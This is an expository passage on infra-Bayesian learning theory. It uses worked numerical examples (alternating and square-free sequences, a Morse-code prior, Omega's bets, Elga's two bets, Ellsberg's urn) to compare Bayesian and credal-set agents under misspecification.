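The pattern need not be exact. Suppose the agent plays Y until more than √n of its first n observations have repeated the one before, and X from then on. Fair coin flips usually make it switch to X within ten turns. But a sequence that mostly alternates can contain 100 spread-out repeats in its first 10,000 turns, and the agent will still be playing Y.

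Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, since it is hard to see why anyone would end up with an agent with this quirk. A theory of which policies training tends to select could perhaps rule out such an agent, but the classical theorems guarantee only low regret, which is not enough to do so.

### A wider hypothesis class

An obvious fix is to enlarge the class of environments. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) has hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state produces a particular observation. A POMDP is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy eventually takes the agent from the first to the second with probability 1, which rules out traps. Any class of communicating POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable. One such POMDP has two states that swap on every turn and produces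 the alternating sequence, so an agent that has learned a class containing it can no longer fail on that sequence.

The agent can also fail on another regular pattern. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10 are square-free while 4, 8 and 9 are not. Suppose the observation is 1 on square-free turns and 0 on the others, so the first ten are 1110111001. A process with finitely many states that is certain to produce one particular sequence must eventually repeat with some period T. The square-free sequence never does, because moving in steps of T from any square-free number eventually leads to a multiple of p², where p is any prime that does not divide T, and the observation there is 0 instead of 1.

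A finite-state process can therefore match the sequence only by luck, and the chance that it has matched so far tends to zero. If the agent plays Y for as long as the match lasts, its regret is the discounted average of these chances, which also tends to zero. The agent has learned every process in the class, but it plays Y forever on the square-free numbers.

The danger comes from sequences that are natural in the real environment but nearly impossible under all of the agent's hypotheses. Matolcsi stresses that a failure on an arbitrary random string would hardly matter, because the agent would almost never meet it. Each enlargement of the hypothesis class covers some of the dangerous sequences but leaves others.

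### A Bayes-optimal agent and the Morse code

Low regret is a weaker requirement than Bayes-optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids these particular failures if all its hypotheses are *oblivious*, meaning that the agent's actions have no effect on its observations, and at least one hypothesis with positive prior probability gives every finite sequence of observations some chance of occurring. Such an agent never plays an action that has a higher loss than another under every observation. If a policy did so after some history, switching to the lower-loss action there would reduce its expected loss, so the policy would not be optimal.

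The argument no longer holds once the agent also considers environments that respond to its actions. In Matolcsi's next example, playing Y still incurs a loss of 1 and playing X incurs none, but every observation of 1 now adds a loss of 10. The true environment is oblivious, so the agent should still always play X. But the agent gives some probability to hypotheses under which playing Y brings more 0s, and getting a 0 instead of a 1 would save more than the loss from playing Y.

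The agent experiments and finds no connection between its actions and the observations. Then it notices that the observations spell out a message in Morse code. The message says that the agent's actions have not mattered so far, but that if it plays Y until turn 1,000, it will get 1,000 turns of 0. The agent complies, but the reward does not come. A new message contains an apology and the same promise for turn 10,000.

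Whether the agent falls for this again depends on its prior. Suppose that for every n the prior gives fairly high probability to a hypothesis in which such messages appear until turn 10ⁿ and the promise is then kept, while every other hypothesis makes Morse code very unlikely. After a few repetitions of the message, the agent assigns the promise a probability of at least one half. On turn t, it weighs a sure loss of 1 against a half chance of saving 10 at around turn 10t. It complies while 5γ^(9t) > 1, which holds until t is about 0.18/(1 − γ), or roughly 1,800 turns for γ = 0.9999. These turns carry about 16 percent of the total weight however patient the agent is, so the regret does not tend to zero.

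None of the hypotheses contains a trap. Each describes a delay of some fixed length, which becomes negligible for a patient enough agent, and the class is learnable. The agent fails because the class does not include the environment that keeps misleading it.

### From environments to laws

In infra-Bayesianism, the agent's hypotheses are *laws*. A policy and an environment together give one probability distribution over histories. With a set of environments, such as all those that respect some regularity, a policy gives one distribution for each environment. A law Λ is the rule that assigns to every policy π the smallest credal set, Λ(π), that contains all the distributions π gives. The 2020 posts used the term "belief functions" for laws.

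Suppose a conservation group looks after a tiger population. If it pays for patrols against poachers, the population has a 6 percent chance of dying out in a given year. If it does nothing, the chance is 8 percent when the tigers' territories are well connected and 20 percent when they are poorly connected, but the connections are hard to measure. A law for this situation has only two states, alive and extinct. After "do nothing" it allows every extinction probability from 8 to 20 percent. The group doesn't need to model the connections, and they may change from year to year in any way, including in response to what the group has done.

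This law is a *coarsening* of a more detailed process. It merges "alive and well connected" with "alive and poorly connected" and keeps every probability that either state could produce, so the law is true if the detailed process is.

The agent judges a policy by its largest expected loss over the set:

E_Λ(π) = the maximum, over all distributions P in Λ(π), of the expected total loss under P.

The *minimax* rule is to choose the policy for which this maximum is smallest. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and the group looks only one year ahead, doing nothing has a worst-case loss of 0.2, so patrols are worth up to 0.14. If the group knew the connections were good, patrols would be worth at most 0.02.

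The regret of a policy π under a law Λ is its worst-case loss E_Λ(π) minus the smallest worst-case loss that any policy could achieve. *Infra-regret* is the average of this regret over a prior on laws. A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies makes the regret under every law in the class tend to zero as γ approaches 1. By the same argument as in the classical theory, if the class is countable and learnable, and the prior gives every law nonzero probability, then the policies with the smallest average worst-case loss learn the class.

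If the true environment is among those that Λ allows, the agent's real expected loss is at most E_Λ(π), which equals the best guarantee available under Λ plus the regret. A patient agent that has learned the class therefore does at least about as well as that guarantee, and this holds for every true law in the class. The agent may still do much worse than someone who knew the whole environment.

### How an agent learns infra-bandits

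An *infra-bandit* is a law that assigns a credal set to each action, with no memory of earlier turns. In Matolcsi's example, action X gives observation 1 a probability between 17 and 31 percent, while action Y only guarantees that observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. If observation 1 is the one to avoid, X is safer, because under Y Murphy could give observation 1 a probability of 1. Observations 2 and 3 would then both have probability 0, which satisfies Y's guarantee.

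Murphy knows the agent's policy and can plan ahead, so the agent has to prepare for more than the worst observation on each turn. Murphy might make a bad action look good for a while in order to exploit the lesson later. A simple policy nevertheless learns every class of infra-bandits. It plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries each of the others from time to time, ever more rarely but without stopping. The proof for a finite class runs as follows:

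- Let c be the smallest worst-case loss per turn that any single action guarantees under the true law, and call that action A. Murphy can always hold the agent to c or more, so no policy guarantees less.
- Whatever Murphy does, each play of A has an expected loss of at most c. After many plays, its average is very unlikely to be much above c.
- Apart from the rare experiments, the agent plays another action only while that action's average is no higher than A's. Its losses on that action therefore average at most about c too.

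Suppose action A gives a loss of 0.3 per turn. Murphy sets the loss for action B at 0.1 for 1,000 turns and then raises it to 1. After 286 turns at the higher loss, B's average loss passes 0.3 and the agent goes back to A. By then it has lost about as much as if it had played A all along, because Murphy had to give it 1,000 turns of low losses to mislead it, and these offset the high losses that followed.

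To go from finite classes of laws to countable ones, we number the laws and have the agent handle more of them as γ approaches 1, slowly enough that its regret on those included so far stays small. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) derives regret rates for a much broader framework of this kind.

Kosoy also proved learnability for classes of finite-state communicating *infra-POMDPs*. These have hidden states, like ordinary POMDPs, but each state-action pair has a credal set of distributions over the next state, and Murphy picks from that set. An infra-POMDP is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy picks. The tiger law is not communicating, because no policy can bring back an extinct population.

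### What the unexplained bits cost

The opening example becomes easy once laws replace environments. The observations there carry no loss, and a very weak law that allows every observation is enough to prevent the failure. If the agent played Y throughout some sequence, Murphy could produce that sequence and make the agent lose 1 per turn, while always playing X guarantees a loss of 0. An agent with low regret under this law must therefore play X nearly all the time, whatever it observes.

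The difficulty arises again when the loss also depends on the observations. Suppose each 1 adds 10 to the loss, as in the Morse-code example, and the class consists of infra-bandits that allow the same range of probabilities for a 1 after either action. The agent again plays Y while the observations alternate and X afterwards.

If the top of the range is below 0.99, Murphy cannot keep the pattern going for long. It lasts 2n turns with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, so the expected number of Y moves is at most 200, which is negligible for a patient agent. If the top is 0.99 or more, Murphy can keep the pattern going but has no reason to. Alternating costs the agent 5 per turn from the observations and 1 from playing Y, a total of 6. Showing a 1 as often as possible costs it at least 9.9. The quirk therefore hardly affects the worst case, and the agent has low regret under every law in the class.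 In a world that really alternates, it still plays Y forever. (If the laws may treat the two actions differently, the failure survives in an agent that also tries X now and then and starts learning properly once the pattern breaks.)

As in the classical case, a wider class removes this failure, because a two-state law describes alternation exactly. Infra-Bayesianism adds laws that describe a sequence only in part. No finite-state law describes the square-free sequence exactly, but Matolcsi points to one that describes much of it. Under this law, every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0, and Murphy chooses the rest. Thirty-six states are enough to track which bits are fixed.

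This law leaves (3/4) × (8/9) = 2/3 of the positions open. The square-free numbers make up 6/π² of all numbers, or about 0.608. If Murphy puts a 1 in every open position, the agent loses 6.67 per turn. If Murphy produces the square-free sequence instead, the agent loses 6.08 per turn from the observations, plus 1 if it responds with Y, for a total of 7.08. Murphy therefore now does better by fooling the agent. An agent that always plays X never loses more than 6.67 per turn under this law, so the agent with the quirk has a regret of at least 0.41, however patient it is. If the law is in the class, an agent with low regret cannot have this quirk.

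The same arithmetic shows how much protection the law gives. On the square-free sequence the agent loses 6.08 per turn plus the share of turns on which it plays Y. Low regret keeps the total near 6.67 or below, so that share can still be as high as 59 percent. Fixing more bits lowers the limit, at the price of a longer clock:

| Multiples at which the bit must be 0 | Share of positions left open | Highest share of Y moves that low regret permits | Clock positions |
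|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.750 | no limit | 4 |
| 4 and 9 | 0.667 | 59% | 36 |
| 4, 9 and 25 | 0.640 | 32% | 900 |
| 4, 9, 25 and 49 | 0.627 | 19% | 44,100 |

With only every fourth bit fixed, Murphy does better by showing 1s in all the open positions, and the failure is possible again. Whether the agent can fail this way depends on how large the unexplained good luck is compared with the loss from the mistake. If the loss from Y were 0.5 instead of 1, the law about fourth and ninth bits would no longer prevent the agent from always playing Y, and the agent would need the law that includes multiples of 25.

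Matolcsi thinks the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that an agent might be able to represent a fairly narrow class of laws that still contains, for every environment the agent is likely to meet, a law close enough to rule out serious failures. Whether such a class exists and how to define "likely to meet" are open questions.

The Morse code can still mislead the agent. This can happen if the prior gives high probability to laws that require Murphy to send the messages and then keep the promise, and no other law with much weight requires Morse code. Under any other law, Murphy could send the messages only with close control over the bits, and with that control Murphy would have done better to show 1s. The policy that is best on average over this prior can therefore treat the promise as genuine and play Y. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, but Matolcsi notes that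 such a prior might also keep the classical agent from failing.

### Why put probabilities on laws?

The Morse-code agent is misled by its prior over laws, and some readers of Gelb's introductory series questioned whether there should be such a prior. One reader counted three layers in the definition of infra-regret: ordinary probabilities inside each distribution, Knightian uncertainty over the distributions in a law, and ordinary probabilities again over the laws. The reader could see the reason for the first two layers but found it strange to average over laws when the regret under each one is a worst case.

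Kosoy answered that averaged regret and worst-case regret are both standard in reinforcement learning, and that the infra-Bayesian versions are direct analogues. With a prior over laws, averaged regret measures how far the agent falls short of one that knew the right law from the start, which makes it a natural measure of learning. But it is optional, and Kosoy's papers with Appel instead bound the worst regret over the whole class of laws. One could also use a set of priors over the laws, which would include both kinds of regret as special cases.

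The reader then asked what the probability of a law could mean, given that an agent uses laws because the truth lies outside its hypotheses. Kosoy replied that even if the class doesn't contain the truth, it can still contain a law that coarsens the truth. One could start with an intractable simplicity prior over complete descriptions of the world and replace each description with a tractable law that coarsens it. The laws would then take the probabilities of the descriptions they replace.

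Kosoy also suggested reading the prior as a way to demand less of the agent under complicated laws, rather than as a belief. An agent should expect to need longer to learn a complicated law, and usually no single regret bound covers a class of laws with unlimited complexity. If the regret averaged over the prior is 0.001, the regret under a law with prior probability 0.01 is at most 0.1, but the average gives no useful bound yet for a law with probability 0.0001.

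Vinayak Pathak had expected the definition to keep ordinary environments as the agent's hypotheses and use a credal set of priors over them. The agent would try to minimise its largest average regret under any of those priors. This quantity is worst-case regret over the environments if the set contains every prior, and ordinary Bayesian regret if it contains only one. Kosoy objected that the proposal does not address realizability. Pathak agreed; he had lost sight of the original goal.

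The alternating sequence shows why the objection is right. The agent that plays Y while the observations alternate has a regret of at most about 2.15 × (1 − γ) in every bandit, so its average regret has the same bound under every prior over bandits. It passes Pathak's test but still fails when the observations alternate, because uncertainty about which complete description is true does not help when all of them are false.

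Averaging over the distributions inside a law also has a technical problem that averaging over laws does not. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy points out that when the space of possibilities has infinitely many dimensions, it is unclear what an average over those distributions would mean.

### How detailed the laws must be

Coarsening helps only if the agent has the resources to use laws that are detailed enough, and the table above suggests that the resources needed can grow quickly. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy called it natural to assume that some prior is both rich and tractable. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computation almost qualifies. The obstacle is, roughly, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Kosoy also took the success of deep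 learning, in which simple algorithms do well across many domains, as a sign that such a prior exists. The agent could also represent its hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to do, and so consider more of them than it could work through one by one.

Matolcsi is less hopeful, and calls the general guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak". To avoid failures like those above, an agent probably needs a very broad class of very detailed laws, and Matolcsi doubts that theory can settle which classes are realistic for an agent smaller than its world. Matolcsi still considers the infra-Bayesian guarantees at least some improvement on the classical ones, which require the agent's hypothesis class to contain a complete model of the environment.

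## Bets offered by someone who can predict the bettor

The agents in the last case failed because their hypotheses left out some pattern in the observations. Hypotheses can also leave out another agent that knows more than the learner and can predict what the learner will do. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first part of Gelb's introductory series, illustrates this with Kosoy's "Dutch-booking Bayesians" thought experiment.

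### Dutch books

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, although the bettor considers each one fair. Suppose a bettor gives "rain tomorrow" a probability of 0.3 but "rain and wind tomorrow" a probability of 0.4, and will buy or sell tickets that pay 1 at those prices. A bookmaker sells the bettor a rain-and-wind ticket for 0.4 and buys a rain ticket from the bettor for 0.3. If there is rain and wind, the two payouts cancel, and if it stays dry, neither ticket pays, so in both cases the bettor loses 0.1. If there is rain without wind, the bettor also owes 1 on the rain ticket and loses 1.1 in total.

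*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) recounts how Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage argued that anyone whose prices break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Bayesians often use this result to argue for exact probabilities, but it assumes that people buy and sell at the same price. An agent that believes the chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45 would buy a ticket on heads for less than 0.3 and sell one for more than 0.45. Peter Walley showed that, under mild conditions, agents with such price ranges are also safe from a sure loss.

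### Omega chooses the question

The thought experiment has two yes-no questions, A and B. Each answer is yes with probability 1/2, independently of the other. A predictor called Omega knows both answers and how the bettor would reply to each question, and it chooses which one to ask. The bettor can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

Bob is a Bayesian with a single joint probability distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bet doesn't influence any of them. If he thinks Omega chooses at random, a bet is worth 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 to him. If he thinks Omega prefers to ask A when the answer is no, he bets on no when he hears A and expects to gain more. Whatever his distribution, once he hears the question, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2, so he always sees a bet worth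 at least 0.05 and takes it.

He would answer both A and B correctly with probability only 1/4. Otherwise, Omega asks him a question he would get wrong. His real expected payoff is 1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475 per round.

This is not strictly a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives the usual definition, which requires a loss in every possible state of the world, but Bob wins a quarter of the rounds, and his overall loss becomes practically certain only after many rounds. An ordinary bookmaker also needs to know only the bettor's prices, while Omega needs to know the answers. Anybody can lose to a better-informed opponent, so Bob's losses don't show that his beliefs are inconsistent. The problem is that he can't justify refusing to bet, even if he strongly suspects that Omega is cheating him, because one side always looks worth taking as long as his distribution doesn't depend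 on his own bet.

### Why Ingrid refuses

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her hypothesis is a credal set containing every joint distribution in which the two answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Omega's choice of question may depend on the answers in any way at all. One member of this set is the following distribution:

| Probability | Answer to A | Answer to B | Omega asks | Payoff from "yes" | Payoff from "no" |
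|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | yes | yes | A | 1.1 | −1 |
| 1/4 | yes | no | B | −1 | 1.1 |
| 1/4 | no | yes | A | −1 | 1.1 |
| 1/4 | no | no | A | −1 | 1.1 |

If Ingrid plans to bet on yes whichever question she hears, her expected payoff under this distribution is −0.475. Betting on no would earn her an expected 0.575, but the set also contains the mirror image of this distribution, under which betting on no has an expected payoff of −0.475. Each of the two plans that bet on yes for one question and no for the other also has an expected payoff of −0.475 under some distribution in the set. If she bets on A and refuses B, her expected payoff can be as low as −0.5, because Omega can ask A exactly when she would get it wrong. Ingrid refuses both questions, because doing so gives her 0 under every distribution in the set.

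Ingrid would bet if she believed any one of these distributions. She refuses because she considers the whole set, and every plan to bet does badly under at least one distribution in it. She only has to admit that she doesn't know how Omega picks its questions, and she doesn't need a model of how it predicts her.

If Omega is harmless, for example because it picks questions by tossing a coin, Ingrid's caution means she gives up 0.05 per round. Over many rounds she can recover most of this if she also considers a law under which Omega's choice is independent of the answers. As with the infra-bandits, she can keep betting while the average payoff stays above zero and otherwise try a bet only rarely.

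### Can Bob learn to refuse?

Bob also sees the results of his bets, so he might learn from them. Suppose he applies Laplace's rule to the answers and always bets on whichever answer has been more common so far. While he bets on yes, three quarters of the answers he sees are no. The answer no soon becomes more common, so he switches to it, and then three quarters of the answers are yes. His estimate of the chance of yes settles at 1/2, which is correct, since half of the answers he sees are yes. Over 1,000 rounds he expects to gain between 50 and 60, but he loses about 475.

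A reader of Kosoy's argument objected that Bayesians can treat the offer of a bet as evidence that the other side has an advantage. That is a good reason to refuse if Omega chooses Bob's side of the bet, as when a stranger offers to sell a used car. But Bob chooses his own side, so if hearing question A is evidence that the answer is no, it is also a reason to bet on no. The evidence gives him a reason to refuse only if it implies that he will be wrong whichever side he picks.

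Bob could form a hypothesis about his chance of being right by recording how often the side he favours turns out to be right. He should refuse a bet when he thinks this chance is below 10/21, or about 0.476. But Omega can exploit this rule too, if Bob sees the answers even in rounds where he refuses. Whenever his estimate is above 10/21, Omega asks a question he would get wrong, if there is one. Whenever it is below, Omega asks one he would get right, and Bob regrets having refused. The estimate stays close to 10/21, and Bob bets in about 55 percent of rounds and loses about 0.26 per round on average.

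To stop losing, Bob needs a hypothesis in which the outcome depends on whether he actually bets. Suppose he gives a prior probability of 0.001 to "whenever I bet, I am wrong three quarters of the time" and the rest to fair odds. Winning 10 of 40 bets then raises the first hypothesis's probability to about 16 percent, above the break-even point of about 9.5 percent, so he refuses to bet. Gelb's series describes the choice as losing to Omega or accepting an odd causal structure, in which an answer seems to depend on the bet. The hypothesis is less odd than it sounds, because Omega's prediction of the bet determines which question Bob hears, and the bet need not change any answer.

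A Bayesian with the right hypothesis therefore escapes this Omega. The argument is stronger as a special case of misspecification, because an opponent who can simulate Bob can behave in ways that none of his hypotheses describes, and he needs a suitable hypothesis for each of them. Ingrid's credal set covers every rule that Omega could use to choose between these two questions, so she doesn't have to think of the rules in advance.

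### A coin that Omega cannot see

Bob has a simpler defence, which is to choose his answer by tossing a fair coin after hearing the question. If Omega cannot foresee the toss, Bob is right half the time whatever Omega asks. He gains 0.05 per round on average, which is better than refusing to bet.

Kosoy anticipated this reply. Bayesian theory allows Bob to toss the coin but gives him no reason to. If he believes that Omega picks questions at random, he expects 0.05 whether he bets on yes, bets on no or follows the coin, so he might as well always bet on yes. Only the coin protects him if he is wrong about Omega, so an agent that judges plans by their worst case has a reason to prefer it. In game theory terms, tossing the coin and picking questions at random form an equilibrium, since neither Bob nor Omega can do better by changing only their own strategy.

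Ingrid can use a coin too, if she has reason to trust it. Her credal set would then contain only distributions in which the coin is fair and independent of both the answers and Omega's choice. Following the coin would have a worst-case value of 0.05, so she would bet.

Infra-Bayesian theory doesn't automatically assume that the bettor's coin is unpredictable. Gelb's series uses deterministic policies and represents a random choice as an action, "use this random number generator", followed by an observation of its output. The generator is then part of the environment, so its output may be biased or predictable. Letting policies randomise directly would assume that every agent has a source of randomness hidden from the rest of the world. A computer program often lacks one, since anyone who knows the starting value of an ordinary random number generator can reproduce all its output. If Omega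 has a chance *q* of foreseeing the toss, following the coin is worth 0.05 − 0.525*q*, so refusing is better once *q* exceeds about 9.5 percent.

### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, makes the opposite charge, that agents with imprecise probabilities can turn down a sure gain. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered two bets on an event H, one right after the other, and that it may accept or refuse each. The first bet wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. The second loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5.

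An agent with a single probability *p* for H values the first bet at 25*p* − 10 and the second at 15 − 25*p*. The first is worth taking if *p* is at least 0.4 and the second if *p* is at most 0.6, so such an agent never has reason to refuse both. Now suppose that the agent's credal set contains every probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The value of each bet changes in a straight line with *p*, so the worst case is always at one of the ends:

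| Bets accepted | Value if *p* = 0.1 | Value if *p* = 0.9 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | −7.5 | 12.5 | −7.5 |
| Second only | 12.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that judged each bet separately would refuse both and get nothing. An infra-Bayesian agent judges whole policies, and the best policy in the table is to accept both. It doesn't need to commit to this policy in advance. Once it holds the first bet, accepting the second raises its worst-case total from −7.5 to 5. If it had refused the first bet, it would also refuse the second and finish with 0. Working backwards, it accepts the first bet because a worst case of 5 is better than 0.

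This reasoning requires the agent to count the bet it already holds and to know that the second bet is coming. Without that knowledge, accepting the first bet risks a loss of 7.5, so the agent may miss the sure gain. An agent with *p* = 0.5 would accept each bet as it came. If the agent also learned something relevant to H between the bets, it would need a rule for revising its credal set that kept it to a sensible plan, which is a harder problem.

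Philosophers have answered Elga along similar lines. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* describes the dispute as being about a principle of sequential choice. Elga thinks that exact probabilities satisfy this principle and that no promising theory of imprecise probabilities does. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga assumes too much about how a rational agent makes a series of decisions, and that agents with imprecise probabilities can choose reasonably.

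The infra-Bayesian agent's imprecision still makes a difference when the bets come separately, even if the agent accepts both when they are offered together. It would refuse either bet if that were the only one on offer. No single probability for H justifies both refusals, because it would have to be below 0.4 and above 0.6. This answers a defender of Elga who might say that accepting both bets makes the agent's imprecision irrelevant.

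Elga also argues against a different view, that scanty evidence can require perfectly rational agents to have imprecise beliefs, and explicitly sets aside the believer's computational limits. The case for infra-Bayesianism depends on those limits. Even if a perfect reasoner ought to have an exact probability for everything, an agent that cannot compute those probabilities still has to decide what to do.

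### Keeping Bayes and restoring the grain of truth

The main rival approach keeps Bayesian agents but enlarges their hypothesis class until it contains their opponents. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show how easily this can fail in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player scores higher in any single round by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. One class contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A Bayesian player's best reply to any beliefs over this class is also in the class. But if we add the strategy that copies the opponent's last move, the best reply can fall outside the enlarged class.

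Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, which answers queries about whether a program will output 1 with a probability above a given threshold. To choose between two actions with expected total rewards v₁ and v₂, both between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (v₁ − v₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The oracle answers yes if the first action is better and no if the second is better, and the agent takes the better action. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, in which case the agent acts at random.

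This gives a Bayesian agent the randomness that Bob lacked. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Wyeth and colleagues proved that when Bayesian players know the rules of a repeated game and have suitable priors over all strategies that use the oracle, their play eventually comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up showing each side about half the time. By the same logic, an Omega that relied on the same oracle could work out how likely Bob was to say yes, but not what he would say next.

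Dean Foster and Peyton Young had argued that such learning must fail if each payoff shifts by a small random amount. Exact ties between actions then have probability zero, so rational players stop randomising, and they either become predictable or fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class of games is countable and excludes shifts by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also determines how programs that never finish are treated, which leaves enough freedom to make the values of two actions exactly equal, as randomising requires.

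Convergence can also fail if the players don't know which game they are in. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but its prior gives high probability to a hypothesis under which showing tails even once brings zero reward forever. It therefore never tries tails, although its prior contains a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each player is close to its best reply then tends to 1 in any computable game, but the agent no longer simply maximises expected reward.

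The agents that Meulemans and colleagues build with reflective oracles do not make the assumption that made Bob exploitable, because they treat their own actions as evidence about the world. Such an agent could learn that its betting on yes is a sign that Omega has picked a question whose answer is no, and that its betting on no is a sign that the answer is yes, so it would refuse both bets. Whether an agent should reason from its own choices in this way is also the central dispute in Newcomb's problem.

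Better forecasts alone would not be enough. Kusum proved that a Solomonoff predictor with a reflective oracle is calibrated on every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary. If it keeps giving probabilities within some range, the weighted share of 1s on those occasions approaches that range, with forecasts near the ends of the range counting less. But Omega could keep the forecast probability of yes very close to 1/2, making the answer no whenever the forecast was slightly above 1/2 and yes whenever it was slightly below. The forecasts would be calibrated, but someone who bet on the answer they rated likelier would lose every time. Omega would need more precision than the oracle allows to determine which side of 1/2 each forecast fell on.

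A reflective oracle is at best limit-computable, and Leike and colleagues describe a search that approximates one. At stage *k*, it assigns answers to the first *k* questions, with a precision that doubles at every stage, and runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps to check that the answers are consistent. If it cannot extend its current answers consistently, it goes back and changes earlier ones, but every answer eventually settles. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical but hope it can lead to practical methods.

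The players must also share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it might hold for members of a common culture. If Bob and Omega shared an oracle, they would have equal computing power, which they do not have in the thought experiment.

Bob's gain from randomising also depends on Omega being unable to foresee his random draws, which in Kusum's version are fresh for every call to the oracle. An Omega that could foresee them would beat him as easily as it beats a Bob who never randomises. He might still learn to refuse, because his class includes the simple environment in which every bet loses three times out of four. He has no such guarantee against an opponent whose behaviour no program with the oracle can describe. Ingrid can refuse without an oracle or a private coin, but against an Omega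 that cannot foresee a coin toss she earns 0 per round, while Bob earns 0.05.

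## Updating on a draw from an urn of unknown composition

Elga's two bets were easy for an infra-Bayesian agent because it learned nothing between them. When an agent does learn something, it can go wrong by revising its credal set in the obvious way, which is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. An urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 illustrates the problem.

### A plan that the agent abandons

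The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and gets 1 for a correct bet.

The agent's credal set contains one distribution for each chance of black, *x*, from 0 to 2/3. Red always has probability 1/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − *x*. Before the draw, the agent compares two plans:

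- The black plan is to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow. It wins on black and on yellow, which together always make up 60 of the 90 balls, so it is worth exactly 2/3.
- The red plan is to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow. It wins unless the ball is black, so its value is 1 − *x*. In the worst case all 60 balls are black, and the plan is worth 1/3.

The agent chooses the black plan. It then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + *x*), which ranges from 1/3 if there are 60 black balls to 1 if there are none. A bet on red now has a worst-case value of 1/3, and a bet on black has a worst-case value of 0, because there may be no black balls. The agent switches to red, so it follows the plan it had valued at 1/3 instead of the one it had valued at 2/3.

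The worst case for a bet on black is an urn with 60 yellow balls. Before the draw, this urn was no worse for the agent than any other, because a yellow ball paid 1, the same as a black one. After the update, the agent still plans for an urn with no black balls but no longer counts the payoff from the yellow balls that replace them.

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, after an observation, it still prefers what its earlier plan prescribed for that observation. If an agent without this property can foresee that it will abandon its plan, it will pay up to 1/3 not to hear the announcement, since without it the agent would bet on black and keep a plan worth 2/3. If it can't foresee this, it may pay to set up the plan to bet on black and then pay again to get out of it.

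*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) points to a starker possibility, in which the agent prefers one plan today but will prefer the other whatever it learns. This happens with the urn if the black plan pays only 0.95 on yellow. Before the agent learns whether the ball is yellow, the black plan's worst-case value is still about 0.63, against 1/3 for the red plan. But if the ball is yellow, the agent will wish it had the red plan, and if the ball is not yellow, the agent will switch to the red plan.

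Bayes' rule never causes such a reversal when the agent has a single distribution. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayes' rule and note that an agent with a single distribution must use the rule to be consistent.

### What the agent has to keep

Updating each distribution separately discards how probable the observation was under that distribution, because it rescales every distribution to a total of 1. For example, the probability of "not yellow" was 1/3 for an urn without black balls and 1 for an urn without yellow balls. Updating this way also discards the reward that the agent would have received if the observation had been different.

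An *a-measure* has room for both. It is a pair (*m*, *b*), in which *m* assigns weights to outcomes as a probability distribution does, except that the weights may add up to any number λ ≥ 0. The number *b* ≥ 0 is the *offset*. If *f* gives the reward for each outcome, the a-measure values it at

*m*(*f*) + *b*,

where *m*(*f*) is the sum of the rewards multiplied by their weights. An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure with λ = 1 and *b* = 0.

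An *infradistribution* is a closed, convex set of a-measures, and its value for *f*, written V(*f*), is the smallest value that any member gives. To fix the scale, a reward of 0 on every outcome must have the value 0, and a reward of 1 on every outcome must have the value 1. The full definition also adds every element that would never change a minimum, so that two infradistributions are the same if they give every reward the same value. Credal sets are the simplest infradistributions.

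One can also drop the set and keep only the function V. On AXRP, Kosoy described this as the dual form of the theory. For a single distribution, V is linear, so half of one ticket plus half of another is worth the average of the two. For an infradistribution, V is concave, so the same bundle is worth at least the average and sometimes more, as with the heads and tails tickets earlier.

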